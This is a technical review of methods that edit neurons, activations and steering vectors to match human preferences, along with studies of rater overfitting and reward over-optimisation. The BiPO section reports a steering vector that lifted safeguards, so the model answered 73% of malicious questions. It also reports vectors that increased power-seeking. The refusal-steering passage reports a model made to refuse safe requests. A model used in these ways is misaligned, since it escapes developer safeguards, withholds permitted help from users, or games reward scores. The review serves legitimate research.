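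Pruning the chosen neurons raised accuracy on the test questions in all 18 combinations of three models and six multiple-choice tests, by 0.6 to 10.3 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 75.19% to 82.35%. Random pruning left 12 of the 18 results unchanged to two decimal places. The comparison with random pruning rules out a benefit from removing arbitrary neurons, but it is a weak control because the random neurons clearly had much less influence on the answers than the chosen ones.

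The consistent gains are surprising given how little data guided the choice. A model with 32 layers and eight possible percentages has 256 candidate edits, and ten questions can produce only 11 different accuracies, so many candidates must tie. With ten judgements per edit, the earlier inequality guarantees only that the 256 measured accuracies are within 0.68 of the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. More examples did not help much. With 20 instead of ten, Llama 2's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 76.23% instead of 78.12%, although both were well above the original 70.52%.

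Ali and colleagues chose a separate edit for each task using examples from that task, so their results show that a few examples can adapt a model to a known task. They present the gains as better generalisation, but the results do not show that an edited model does better on tasks nobody considered. The same applies to their tests in eight other languages, where they chose and tested each edit in the same language. The tests also do not establish that the pruned neurons supported shortcuts. Pruning could instead have raised accuracy by removing neurons that made the model favour a particular answer option. A test set in which a known shortcut fails would distinguish these explanations.

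### Rewarding a program for good edits

A program can also learn to make edits by trial and error, with a numerical reward in place of a mentor's approval. Malik (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, trained such programs on small classifiers. One version multiplied each weight in a layer by a number between 0 and 1, and another added a number between −0.05 and 0.05. After each change, the program received the reward

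R = αU + βO

U measures general performance, O measures progress on the purpose of the edit, and α and β determine how much each counts.

One task was to correct a classifier of toxic comments that had learned to treat words such as "black" as signs of toxicity. Editing only the final layer raised accuracy on artificial sentences designed to expose this bias from 55.4% to 61.8% by multiplication and to 62.5% by addition. These results had a standard deviation of about three points across five repetitions. Accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 83.9% to 82.9% and 83.2% respectively. Ordinary further training of the final layer left accuracy on the artificial sentences at 55.5%.

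A developer still has to decide how much accuracy on ordinary comments to give up. The additive edit gained 7.16 points on the artificial sentences and lost 0.73 on ordinary comments. It therefore raises the reward unless the weight on ordinary comments (α) is more than about 9.8 times the weight on the artificial sentences (β), in which case the developer should reject it.

The reward also doesn't separate real corrections from shortcuts that raise the score. In a second task, the program had to make a digit classifier forget the number 7. Accuracy on sevens dropped from 89.6% to almost zero, while accuracy on the other digits rose from 92.8% to 93.5%. An edit that only stopped the network from answering "7" would produce the same pattern, because the network would also stop mistaking other digits for sevens. The network might still represent sevens internally after such an edit.

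### Accepting an edit after a paired test

Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Kolpona*, edited single neurons and tested each edit on tasks not used to design it. Their models write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and a simulation can check whether each circuit works. The language model Claude proposed the edits under the researchers' supervision. In the smaller of the two models, Qwen3.5-4B, each edit replaced a rarely active neuron with a new one designed to prevent a particular mistake.

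One new neuron became active where a binary number began and lowered the scores of the digits 2 to 9. Another was always active and lowered the score of the word "Wait", which the model tended to use to prolong its reasoning. The second neuron is a form of activation biasing.

To test an edit, the researchers gave the original and edited models the same tasks with the same random settings. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't show which is better, so they used the exact version of McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. If the edit makes no difference on average, either model is equally likely to be the one that solves each of these tasks.

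Suppose there are 40 tasks, and the models differ on eight. If the edited model alone solves seven of these and the original alone solves one, the chance of a result at least this good from a useless edit is

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 9/256 ≈ 3.5%

There are eight ways to get seven heads in eight tosses and one way to get eight. With a limit of 5%, the edit passes. If the split were six to two, the probability would be (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or about 14.5%, and the edit would fail despite a net gain of four tasks.

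Farazi and colleagues kept an edit if it eliminated the targeted mistake, introduced no new kind of mistake, and gained more tasks than it lost, even if it did not pass the exact test on its own. When the models differ on eight tasks, a useless edit would meet the last condition 36% of the time. The researchers therefore applied the exact test to groups of accepted edits, using many more tasks. In one comparison on 10,824 problems, the gain was 1.3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.008.

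They also derived a limit on what an edit can achieve. If an edit changes the model's output on a share d of tasks, turns failure into success on a share r of those, and turns success into failure on a share s of those, accuracy rises by d(r − s). For example, an edit that changes 10% of outputs, corrects 30% of them and makes 10% of them wrong raises accuracy by only two percentage points. Even fully correcting a rare mistake raises overall accuracy only slightly, so a small test will often miss the improvement.

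The table shows the percentage of tasks the smaller model solved without tools, before and after sixteen of its neurons were edited.

| Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2, circuits | 31.7% | 55.4% |
| RTLLM v2.1, circuits | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| ChipBench, circuits | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval+, Python | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| MBPP+, Python | 67.7% | 77.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Python | 42.0% | 43.5% |

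The researchers used a mistake revealed by VerilogEval to plan a later round of edits, so the VerilogEval result is partly tuned to the test. They did not use the other tests to build the edits, so the gains in Python are the best evidence of transfer. On HumanEval+, the edited model solved 16 problems that the original had failed and failed five that the original had solved. By the coin-toss calculation, the probability of a result at least that favourable is 1.3%, or 2.7% if equally lopsided results in either direction count, as in the paper's figure. The small gain on LiveCodeBench could be chance.

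This transfer contrasts with the results on racial bias, probably because the main fault was not specific to circuits. The first round of edits targeted runaway reasoning, and the number of VerilogEval answers that hit the length limit fell from 152 to 25 out of 312. A model that never finishes its answer will also fail a Python problem. The edits did little to fix errors in a circuit's logic, which don't show up in any single word or symbol.

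A developer could run the same test with people instead of the simulation. Held-out raters would see the original and edited models' answers to new questions, in random order, and the developer would count how often they preferred each model's answers. The test would need several raters so that one person's taste did not decide the result.

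## Activation biases fitted to human preferences

Farazi and colleagues could design their neurons by hand because they knew exactly which mistakes they wanted to prevent. Preferences are harder to turn into numbers, because a mentor can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to describe the difference or say how much each activation should change. Researchers have therefore developed ways to calculate an offset from the comparison.

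### Subtracting one prompt from another

The simplest method needs only two short prompts. In activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced, the prompts differ in the property that the developer wants to change, such as "Love" and "Hate". The developer runs the model on each prompt and records the activations that enter one layer, h₊ and h₋. The difference between them is the steering vector. When the model later responds to a user, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations h at the same layer:

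h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Suppose the layer has only three activations. "Love" produces (2, 1, 0) and "Hate" produces (0, 1, 1), so the steering vector is (2, 0, −1). With a strength c of 2, the offset is (4, 0, −2). If the user's prompt produces (1, 3, 2), the edited activations are (5, 3, 0). The second number stays the same because "Love" and "Hate" have the same value there. A strength of −2 would give (−3, 3, 4) and push the model towards hate.

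In GPT-2-XL, one of the models Turner and colleagues tested, the layer has a separate list of 1,600 numbers, instead of three, for each position in the prompt. They compare the offset to a bias term because it doesn't depend on what the user writes.

A vector for weddings, applied at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. A weaker version lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and preserved the model's predictions on unrelated text. But changing the subject or mood can also make an answer less relevant. With a vector for love, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", which is more loving but no longer answers the prompt.

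Turner and colleagues measured this side effect when they used activation addition to reduce toxicity. In the table, disfluency is the perplexity of the continuations, and relevance is their similarity to the prompt, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Method | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | None | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | Prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
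| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | Activation addition | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | None | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Activation addition | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Activation addition reduced toxicity by 16% on OPT but raised disfluency by more than half. On Llama 3, both changes were small. Prompting made OPT more toxic, but this is weak evidence against prompting in general, because the result comes from an earlier study and OPT, unlike current assistants, was not trained to follow instructions.

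### Training the vector on preferred and rejected answers

A single pair of prompts can differ in unintended ways. "Love" and "Hate", for example, also appear in different phrases and contexts, and subtracting their activations includes those differences in the vector. Rimsky and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the activation differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with an answer that shows the target behaviour and the other with an answer that shows its opposite.

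*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that even this average may not represent what the model will write. In one test, the question was whether to report a discovery of buried gold or secretly keep it. The researchers appended the answer in favour of keeping it, added the wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama 2 continue. The model still advised against keeping the gold. The activations came from the model reading a greedy answer rather than preparing to give one. Features that detect a word without making the model more likely to write it cause the same difficulty.

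Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), instead adjusts the vector according to how it changes the probability of complete answers. Each training example has a question, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. If p is an answer's probability under the original model and pᵥ is its probability with the vector v added, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(pᵥ(y⁺)/p(y⁺)) − log(pᵥ(y⁻)/p(y⁻))])

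The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the edited model departs from the original. Suppose β is 1, and the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04. When v is zero, the edited model is identical to the original, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If v doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected answer's, the term in square brackets becomes log 2 − log 0.5 = log 4. Since σ(log 4) = 0.8, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

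The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If a vector halved the probability of the preferred answer and divided that of the rejected answer by 16, the loss would be even lower, at about 0.12. Cao and colleagues expect preferred answers to become more likely, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, and the model could move towards a third answer that the mentor never saw.

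Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used way to train language models on preferences, has a loss of the same form but adjusts the model's weights. BiPO trains only the vector for one layer. At each step it randomly adds or subtracts the vector, and when it subtracts, it rewards the rejected answer instead. This should produce a vector that works like a slider, with the preferred behaviour at one end and the rejected behaviour at the other.

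Adding the vector to Llama 2 made its answers to open-ended questions more power-seeking, and subtracting it made them less so. GPT-4, a larger language model, rated the answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.67 without the vector, 2.38 with it added and 1.20 with it subtracted. The same method can also weaken safeguards. With a vector trained for this purpose added, the model answered 73% of malicious questions, up from 0%. Subtracting that vector cut the success rate of a known attack from 16% to 0%.

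Cao and colleagues then added two vectors at once. The last column of the table gives each behaviour's score when they added both its own vector and the one named in brackets.

| Behaviour | No vector | Its own vector | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 (wealth-seeking) |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 (power-seeking) |
| Accepting less helpful or honest goals | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 (hallucination) |
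| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 (accepting such goals) |

In every case, adding the second vector strengthened the first behaviour. Cao and colleagues present this as a useful synergy, but it would be a side effect for a mentor who wanted to change only one behaviour. They could have measured this effect directly by scoring power-seeking with only the wealth-seeking vector applied.

The vectors hardly changed the model's general knowledge. On 1,710 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the original model answered 45.9% correctly, and adding or subtracting any of four vectors gave between 45.4% and 46.0%. This test used a strength of 1, although some of the paper's examples used 2. The vectors also worked on two models that other developers had made by training Llama 2 further, including a Chinese version that the researchers tested with translated questions. It probably helped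 that this version was built from Llama 2, so a vector may not transfer to an unrelated model.

Language models wrote the questions and answers for the four personality traits, and GPT-4 judged the results, although Cao and colleagues describe their data as human preferences. The experiment shows that a vector can fit a set of choices, but not that held-out people would prefer the edited model.

### Removing a direction from the weights

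A steering vector adds the same offset whether or not the unwanted property is present, while projection removes only as much of the property as is present, as in the earlier example of subtracting a feature's pattern. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProFS, which uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts to find unwanted directions, then removes them permanently from the weights.

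For each pair, ProFS subtracts the activations for the non-toxic text from those for the toxic text. It then removes the part of every difference that lies along the average activation for non-toxic texts, because this average mostly represents common words and punctuation. Next, it looks for the direction v, of length 1, along which the remaining differences t₁, t₂ and so on are largest. This is the direction that maximises

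(t₁·v)² + (t₂·v)² + …

ProFS usually finds several such directions, each at right angles to the others. Finally, it changes the weights W that carry a layer's neuron outputs into the main stream:

W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

After this edit, those neurons can't add anything along v. The researchers edited only the middle and later layers, where the edit reduced toxicity with the least harm to the model.

People can inspect the directions by listing the words each one promotes. In one layer of GPT-2 Medium, the first two directions promoted swear words and insults, while the third and fourth promoted words about news and politics. Removing two directions therefore made sense for this model, and removing four might have damaged its ability to discuss politics. The researchers removed ten directions from the larger models.

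They compared ProFS with DPO on GPT-2 Medium, giving ProFS 500 pairs and DPO 2,000.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| DPO | 36.36% | 29.86 |
| ProFS | 26.83% | 32.50 |
| ProFS without removing the average | 9.91% | 94.89 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO did with a quarter of the data, but it also raised perplexity more. In the last row, the edit also removed the direction for common words, and the model produced nonsense.

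Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the labels in some of the 500 pairs, so that the toxic text was marked as preferred. These errors made DPO less effective, but ProFS hardly changed even when half the labels were wrong, because swapping the texts in a pair turns t into −t, and (−t·v)² equals (t·v)². Suppose four pairs all have the difference (2, 0). If two are mislabelled, the four differences average to zero, and a steering vector calculated from that average would do nothing. The sum of squares stays the same, so ProFS still finds the direction (1, 0).

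The drawback of this robustness is that ProFS doesn't use the mentor's opinion about which text in a pair is better. A mentor who preferred every toxic text would get almost the same edit as one who rejected them all. The useful human judgement is the earlier decision to pair texts that differ in toxicity and to remove that difference. If people disagree about whether long or short answers are better, ProFS can find the direction for length, but it can't use their votes to decide which way to move the model.

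A program generated the toxic texts for the toxicity experiments, and not all of them were toxic. The researchers also tried ProFS on a broader set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o mini, another language model, preferred the edited version of Mistral-7B to the original in 78.2% of comparisons, compared with 74.1% for DPO. But GPT-4 had written the preferred answers in the training data, so some of this gain may reflect a style that the two related models share.

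### What preference training changes inside a model

If ordinary preference training worked by silencing a few harmful neurons, a mentor might be able to find and silence them without the training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations, and used the probe's weights as a direction for toxicity. They then found the 128 neurons whose outgoing weights pointed most closely in this direction. Several of these clearly promoted swear words or insults.

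DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but did not remove these neurons. Their weights, like those in the rest of the network, barely changed. The neurons became less active because earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that triggered them. In effect, DPO learned its own offset, spread across many neurons.

Most of the neurons that carried this offset were nearly inactive. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually outputs a small negative number instead of zero. Suppose 1,000 neurons each output −0.1, and training changes one outgoing weight of each by −0.01. Each neuron then adds 0.001 to the stream, and together they add 1. No single neuron would look important, but the total can be enough to keep a toxic neuron from firing.

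The toxic neurons are still there, so the behaviour can return after later changes to the model, as Lee and colleagues confirmed. They also asked whether changing only the network's bias terms could reproduce the effect of DPO, but left the question for future work.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction in toxicity came from the toxic neurons becoming less active. In each of four models, they selected the 256 neurons that pointed most closely in the toxic direction. They set these neurons' activations in the original model to their average values after DPO, then measured toxicity again. These neurons accounted for 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

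To find the rest, they classified neurons by their activation and by how closely their outgoing weights align with the toxic direction. The product of the two is the neuron's contribution to toxicity. If neuron A has an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 2, it contributes 1. If neuron B has an alignment of −0.5 and an activation of −0.2, it contributes 0.1. Training can lower the total by 0.05 by either reducing A's activation to 1.9 or raising B's to −0.1. A mentor reading descriptions of the neurons might reject A, but would have no reason to notice B, which promotes harmless words and is hardly active.

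The neurons whose changes reduced toxicity fall into four groups, according to whether the alignment and the activation are each positive or negative. The table gives toxicity scores for the original model, the model with different neurons set to their values after DPO, and two complete methods.

| Change | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
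| 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Group like neuron A | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Activation edit without training | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

Changing the whole group that resembles neuron A had little effect in the three larger models. Changing all four groups had an effect similar to DPO's, and a larger effect in two models. The effect can exceed DPO's because DPO also made slightly under half of the neurons contribute more to toxicity, and the four groups exclude those neurons.

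The last row shows an edit that Yang and colleagues designed to imitate these small, widespread shifts. It changes activations according to how each neuron's outgoing weights align with the toxic direction. The edit needs no preference pairs, although the probe used for this version needed labelled comments. It reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, with lower perplexity. On Llama, perplexity was about 7.0 originally, 7.1 after the edit and 14.7 after DPO. But the edited models did worse than the DPO models on another quality test, which compared their continuations of Wikipedia sentences with the real ones.

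Editing a few neurons could achieve more than these results show. Yang and colleagues gave the 256 neurons the modest changes that DPO had made, whereas a mentor could silence them completely or change them much more. Lee and colleagues subtracted a large multiple of a single neuron's outgoing weights from the last layer, which lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, about 60% of the effect of DPO, with a similar rise in perplexity.

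A mentor who edits only a few neurons thus has to choose between a gentle edit that may do very little and a strong one that risks side effects. AURA's better results came from weakening many neurons by graded amounts. People can't review that many neurons, but they can judge examples or a direction and let a program spread the change across the neurons.

### Usable strengths and off-target changes

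Any model is eventually damaged as offsets get stronger, so the practical question is how much useful change is possible before that happens. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 autoencoder features related to social bias and political views, and added a constant offset in the direction of one feature at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20.

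The model's score on a broad test of knowledge stayed close to normal for all 29 features at settings between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the score fell sharply, and some extreme settings made the model unusable. Several features had surprising effects even within that range.

| Feature | Change in strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias up 10%, age bias up 13% |
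| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Overall bias down about 3%, age bias down 17% |
| Opposition to abortion | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers up 50%, anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigration | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% |

A mentor who saw the label "gender bias awareness" would probably strengthen the feature to make the model fairer, but doing so would make the model more biased on this test. The label described the texts that activated the feature, not its effect. The feature for opposition to abortion also had a much larger effect on answers about immigration than the immigration feature did.

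The two most promising features were for multiple perspectives and neutrality. Strengthening either reduced bias scores for all nine social categories in the test, although strengthening the neutrality feature may have slightly lowered accuracy. A third feature, for political neutrality, raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic treats an even split as neutral, which is reasonable for a two-sided question, but people who think one side is right might disagree that the model had improved.

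These measurements are noisy because they rely on only ten sampled answers per question, and they all come from multiple-choice tests. Anthropic suggests that human comparisons of the steered models' answers would give a more complete evaluation, but did not collect any.

Steering can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that strengthening features for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, made the model reject more safe requests. The edit also lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question in those tests, so the edit must have harmed its answers in some other way.

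Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, tried to prevent such refusals by including them in the objective. Their method edits autoencoder features to make a model follow an instruction, such as keeping a story realistic when the user asks for magic. A search program tries different strengths for the chosen features and scores the results by

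R = instruction followed − unjustified refusal + quality

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and quality lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model replies "I cannot answer this question". The reply contains no magic, so it gets 1 for following the instruction, but it loses 1 for refusing. With a quality of 0.2, its total is 0.2. A well-written reply that breaks the instruction might score 0.9, and one that works the user's idea into a realistic story might score 1.8. Without the penalty, the refusal would score higher than the reply that broke the instruction.

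On a new collection of 1,212 examples, three models with the edits followed instructions 2.3 to 3 times as often as a baseline without control. During the search, the language model itself supplied all three scores, and no mentor rated the answers. GPT-4o evaluated the final results, so an answer that both models wrongly considered good would count as a success.

### Reliability on new inputs

An average improvement can hide cases where steering does the opposite of what the developer intended. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors fail on some inputs and have the reverse effect on others. Suppose a vector makes the wanted answer 20 percentage points more likely on 70% of questions and 20 points less likely on the rest. The average gain is 8 points, even though responses get worse on 30% of questions. Stronger steering would increase both effects. Cao and colleagues likewise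 describe activation addition from a single pair of prompts as inconsistent across behaviours and prompts.

Choosing the layer and strength on separate examples can help avoid a poor setting. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trained a vector on 300 examples for each of eight kinds of social bias, then picked the layer where the activations for the two kinds of example were easiest to separate and the strength that worked best on a validation set. However, one fixed strength can't suit both the inputs that the vector improves and those where it has the opposite effect. A developer also needs to count these two groups separately, as in the paired test for *Kolpona*.

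It is also unclear whether steering works better than asking the model to behave differently. In Anthropic's preliminary tests on abortion and immigration, prompting and feature steering had about the same effect on the intended topic, and about the same effect on the other topic. If this holds more widely, developers who can prompt a model may have little reason to edit its activations for such topics. The tests predate current models, and Anthropic warns that they were limited.

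Comparisons with fine-tuning depend heavily on what researchers count as a drawback. ProFS and Yang and colleagues' edit both matched or beat DPO at reducing toxicity in most of their tests, and needed either less data or no paired preferences. But toxicity is an unusually favourable case, because a probe or a list of words can identify much of it. A preference such as one for tactful criticism may have no single direction that an edit could add or remove.

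Some developers now build the controls into the model from the start. According to Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company's model Steerling-8B passes everything it generates through concepts that people can read and adjust. A developer can suppress the concepts behind a harmful answer, or copy the concept activations of a reply such as "I cannot help with that" onto a harmful prompt. The company claims these controls reduced the share of harmful prompts producing harmful responses from 80% to 29%, a better result than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

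The fine-tuned model in this comparison was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, not Steerling-8B, so the difference could come from the models as well as the methods. Copying a refusal onto a prompt is also bound to reduce harmful answers. It is harder to avoid refusing harmless requests, and the published figures cover only harmful ones. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test how reliable the controls are.

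## Evidence that models overfit to the people who rate them

A model or an edit fitted to human ratings can satisfy the raters and still be bad, for three reasons. There may be too few ratings, so it fits chance patterns in the sample. The ratings may come from a group whose tastes other people don't share. Or the raters may prefer answers that flatter or persuade them to answers that are correct. Collecting more ratings fixes only the first problem. Most research on these failures concerns training whole models, not editing units.

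### Too few ratings

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how many comparisons a reward model needs before it can predict preferences. Human comparisons were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on different amounts of these data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the reward models, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

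People would probably have to supply more than 2,000 judgements, because they sometimes choose carelessly, while the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher. Beyond that threshold, more data gave better results, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the size of the improvement. The threshold applies to a model that must score answers to all kinds of request. Choosing among a few edits is a much smaller problem and needs fewer judgements, as the earlier bound shows.

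The number of comparisons can exaggerate how much information people have given. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem. Similarly, a mentor who ranks nine drafts from an edited model has not given 36 independent judgements.

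### Models that recognise who wrote the examples

A model can also learn the habits of particular people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this with BERT on three language datasets. Crowdworkers had written the examples, and a small number of them had written most of each dataset. OpenBookQA contains science questions, and CommonsenseQA questions about everyday knowledge. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

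The researchers first told the model who had written each example. They then held out all the examples by a group of five writers and trained the model on everyone else's. They compared its accuracy on the held-out examples with its accuracy on a random selection of the same size, and did this for five groups in each dataset.

| Collection | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without the writer's identity | Accuracy with it | Change on unseen writers (points) |
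|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Telling the model who wrote each example improved its performance in all three collections, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The model could often identify the writer from the text alone. When trained to recognise the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, it achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but on MNLI the scores were below 0.5.

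Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for every group of unseen writers, by an average of 16.7 points. The CommonsenseQA results are too noisy to show a clear loss, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points, and accuracy on MNLI rose in some cases and fell in others.

To test whether unseen writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out the examples of one productive writer at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of them into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions were just harder, training on a few of them should have made little difference. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and its writers contributed more evenly.

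### New raters from the same background

Ouyang and colleagues found much less dependence on particular people. About 40 contractors supplied the training data for InstructGPT. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied none, preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. In a second test, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the held-out group. Guessing would be right half the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for the held-out group.

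The results differ from those of Geva and colleagues partly because the people did different jobs. Crowdworkers who write questions leave traces of their style, which a model can use to identify the writer and predict the answer. InstructGPT's reward model received only a customer's prompt and some answers, mostly by other models, with nothing to identify the labeller who had compared them. It could learn the labellers' average preferences but couldn't adapt to each labeller. It also had comparisons for 33,000 prompts, whereas OpenBookQA has fewer than 5,500 questions.

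This distinction also applies to unit edits. A mentor who rates outputs has the same role as the InstructGPT labellers, while one who writes the contrasting prompts for a steering vector, or the sentence pairs for choosing which neurons to prune, has the same role as the question writers. If a mentor who writes examples always makes the unwanted ones longer or angrier, the edit may target length or anger.

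Neither InstructGPT test could reveal a taste that all the labellers shared. The held-out labellers came from the same two companies as the others, although they had not taken the same screening test. GPT-3 was also an easy comparison because it was not trained to follow instructions, so people with quite different tastes could agree that InstructGPT was better. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general. They call the test preliminary and ask for studies of broader groups and of questions people disagree about.

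*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections of human preferences. HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowdworkers who imagined that they had written the requests, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, collected to study differences in values. The paper measures how far each group favoured answers that agreed with the user, using a language model to rate every answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It does not train on one group and test on another.

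| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The groups differ less than they appear to in the last column, because ties are much more common in Community Alignment. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

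The groups differed more when the user made a mistaken claim about morality or a personal relationship. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment raters disfavoured it by 2.3 points. The two groups also judged different conversations under different instructions, so nationality or culture may not explain the difference. A developer would still reward agreement with such claims if they took a mentor's votes from Chatbot Arena, but not if they took them from Community Alignment.

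### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even with plenty of ratings from suitable people, a model can exploit the difference between what a reward model predicts and what the raters want. Gao and colleagues measured this with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. With both methods, the trained reward model's score kept rising, while the score from the gold model, which stood in for human raters, rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

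The curve depends on how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions of answers. With d as its square root, the gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation undoes the improvement. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and falls back to 0.75 at d = 3. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so these distances correspond to choosing the best of about 6, 150 and 22,000 answers. A developer who generated 22,000 answers would get one no better than the best of six, although the reward model would score it much higher.

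Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Scores peaked higher with larger and better-trained reward models. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If true quality X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, an answer that scores s points above average is on average better by

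s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is actually better by 1. Stricter selection gives half the apparent improvement but never makes the answers worse, so the fall must come from another kind of error, such as inaccurate reward model scores for unusual answers that were absent from its training data.

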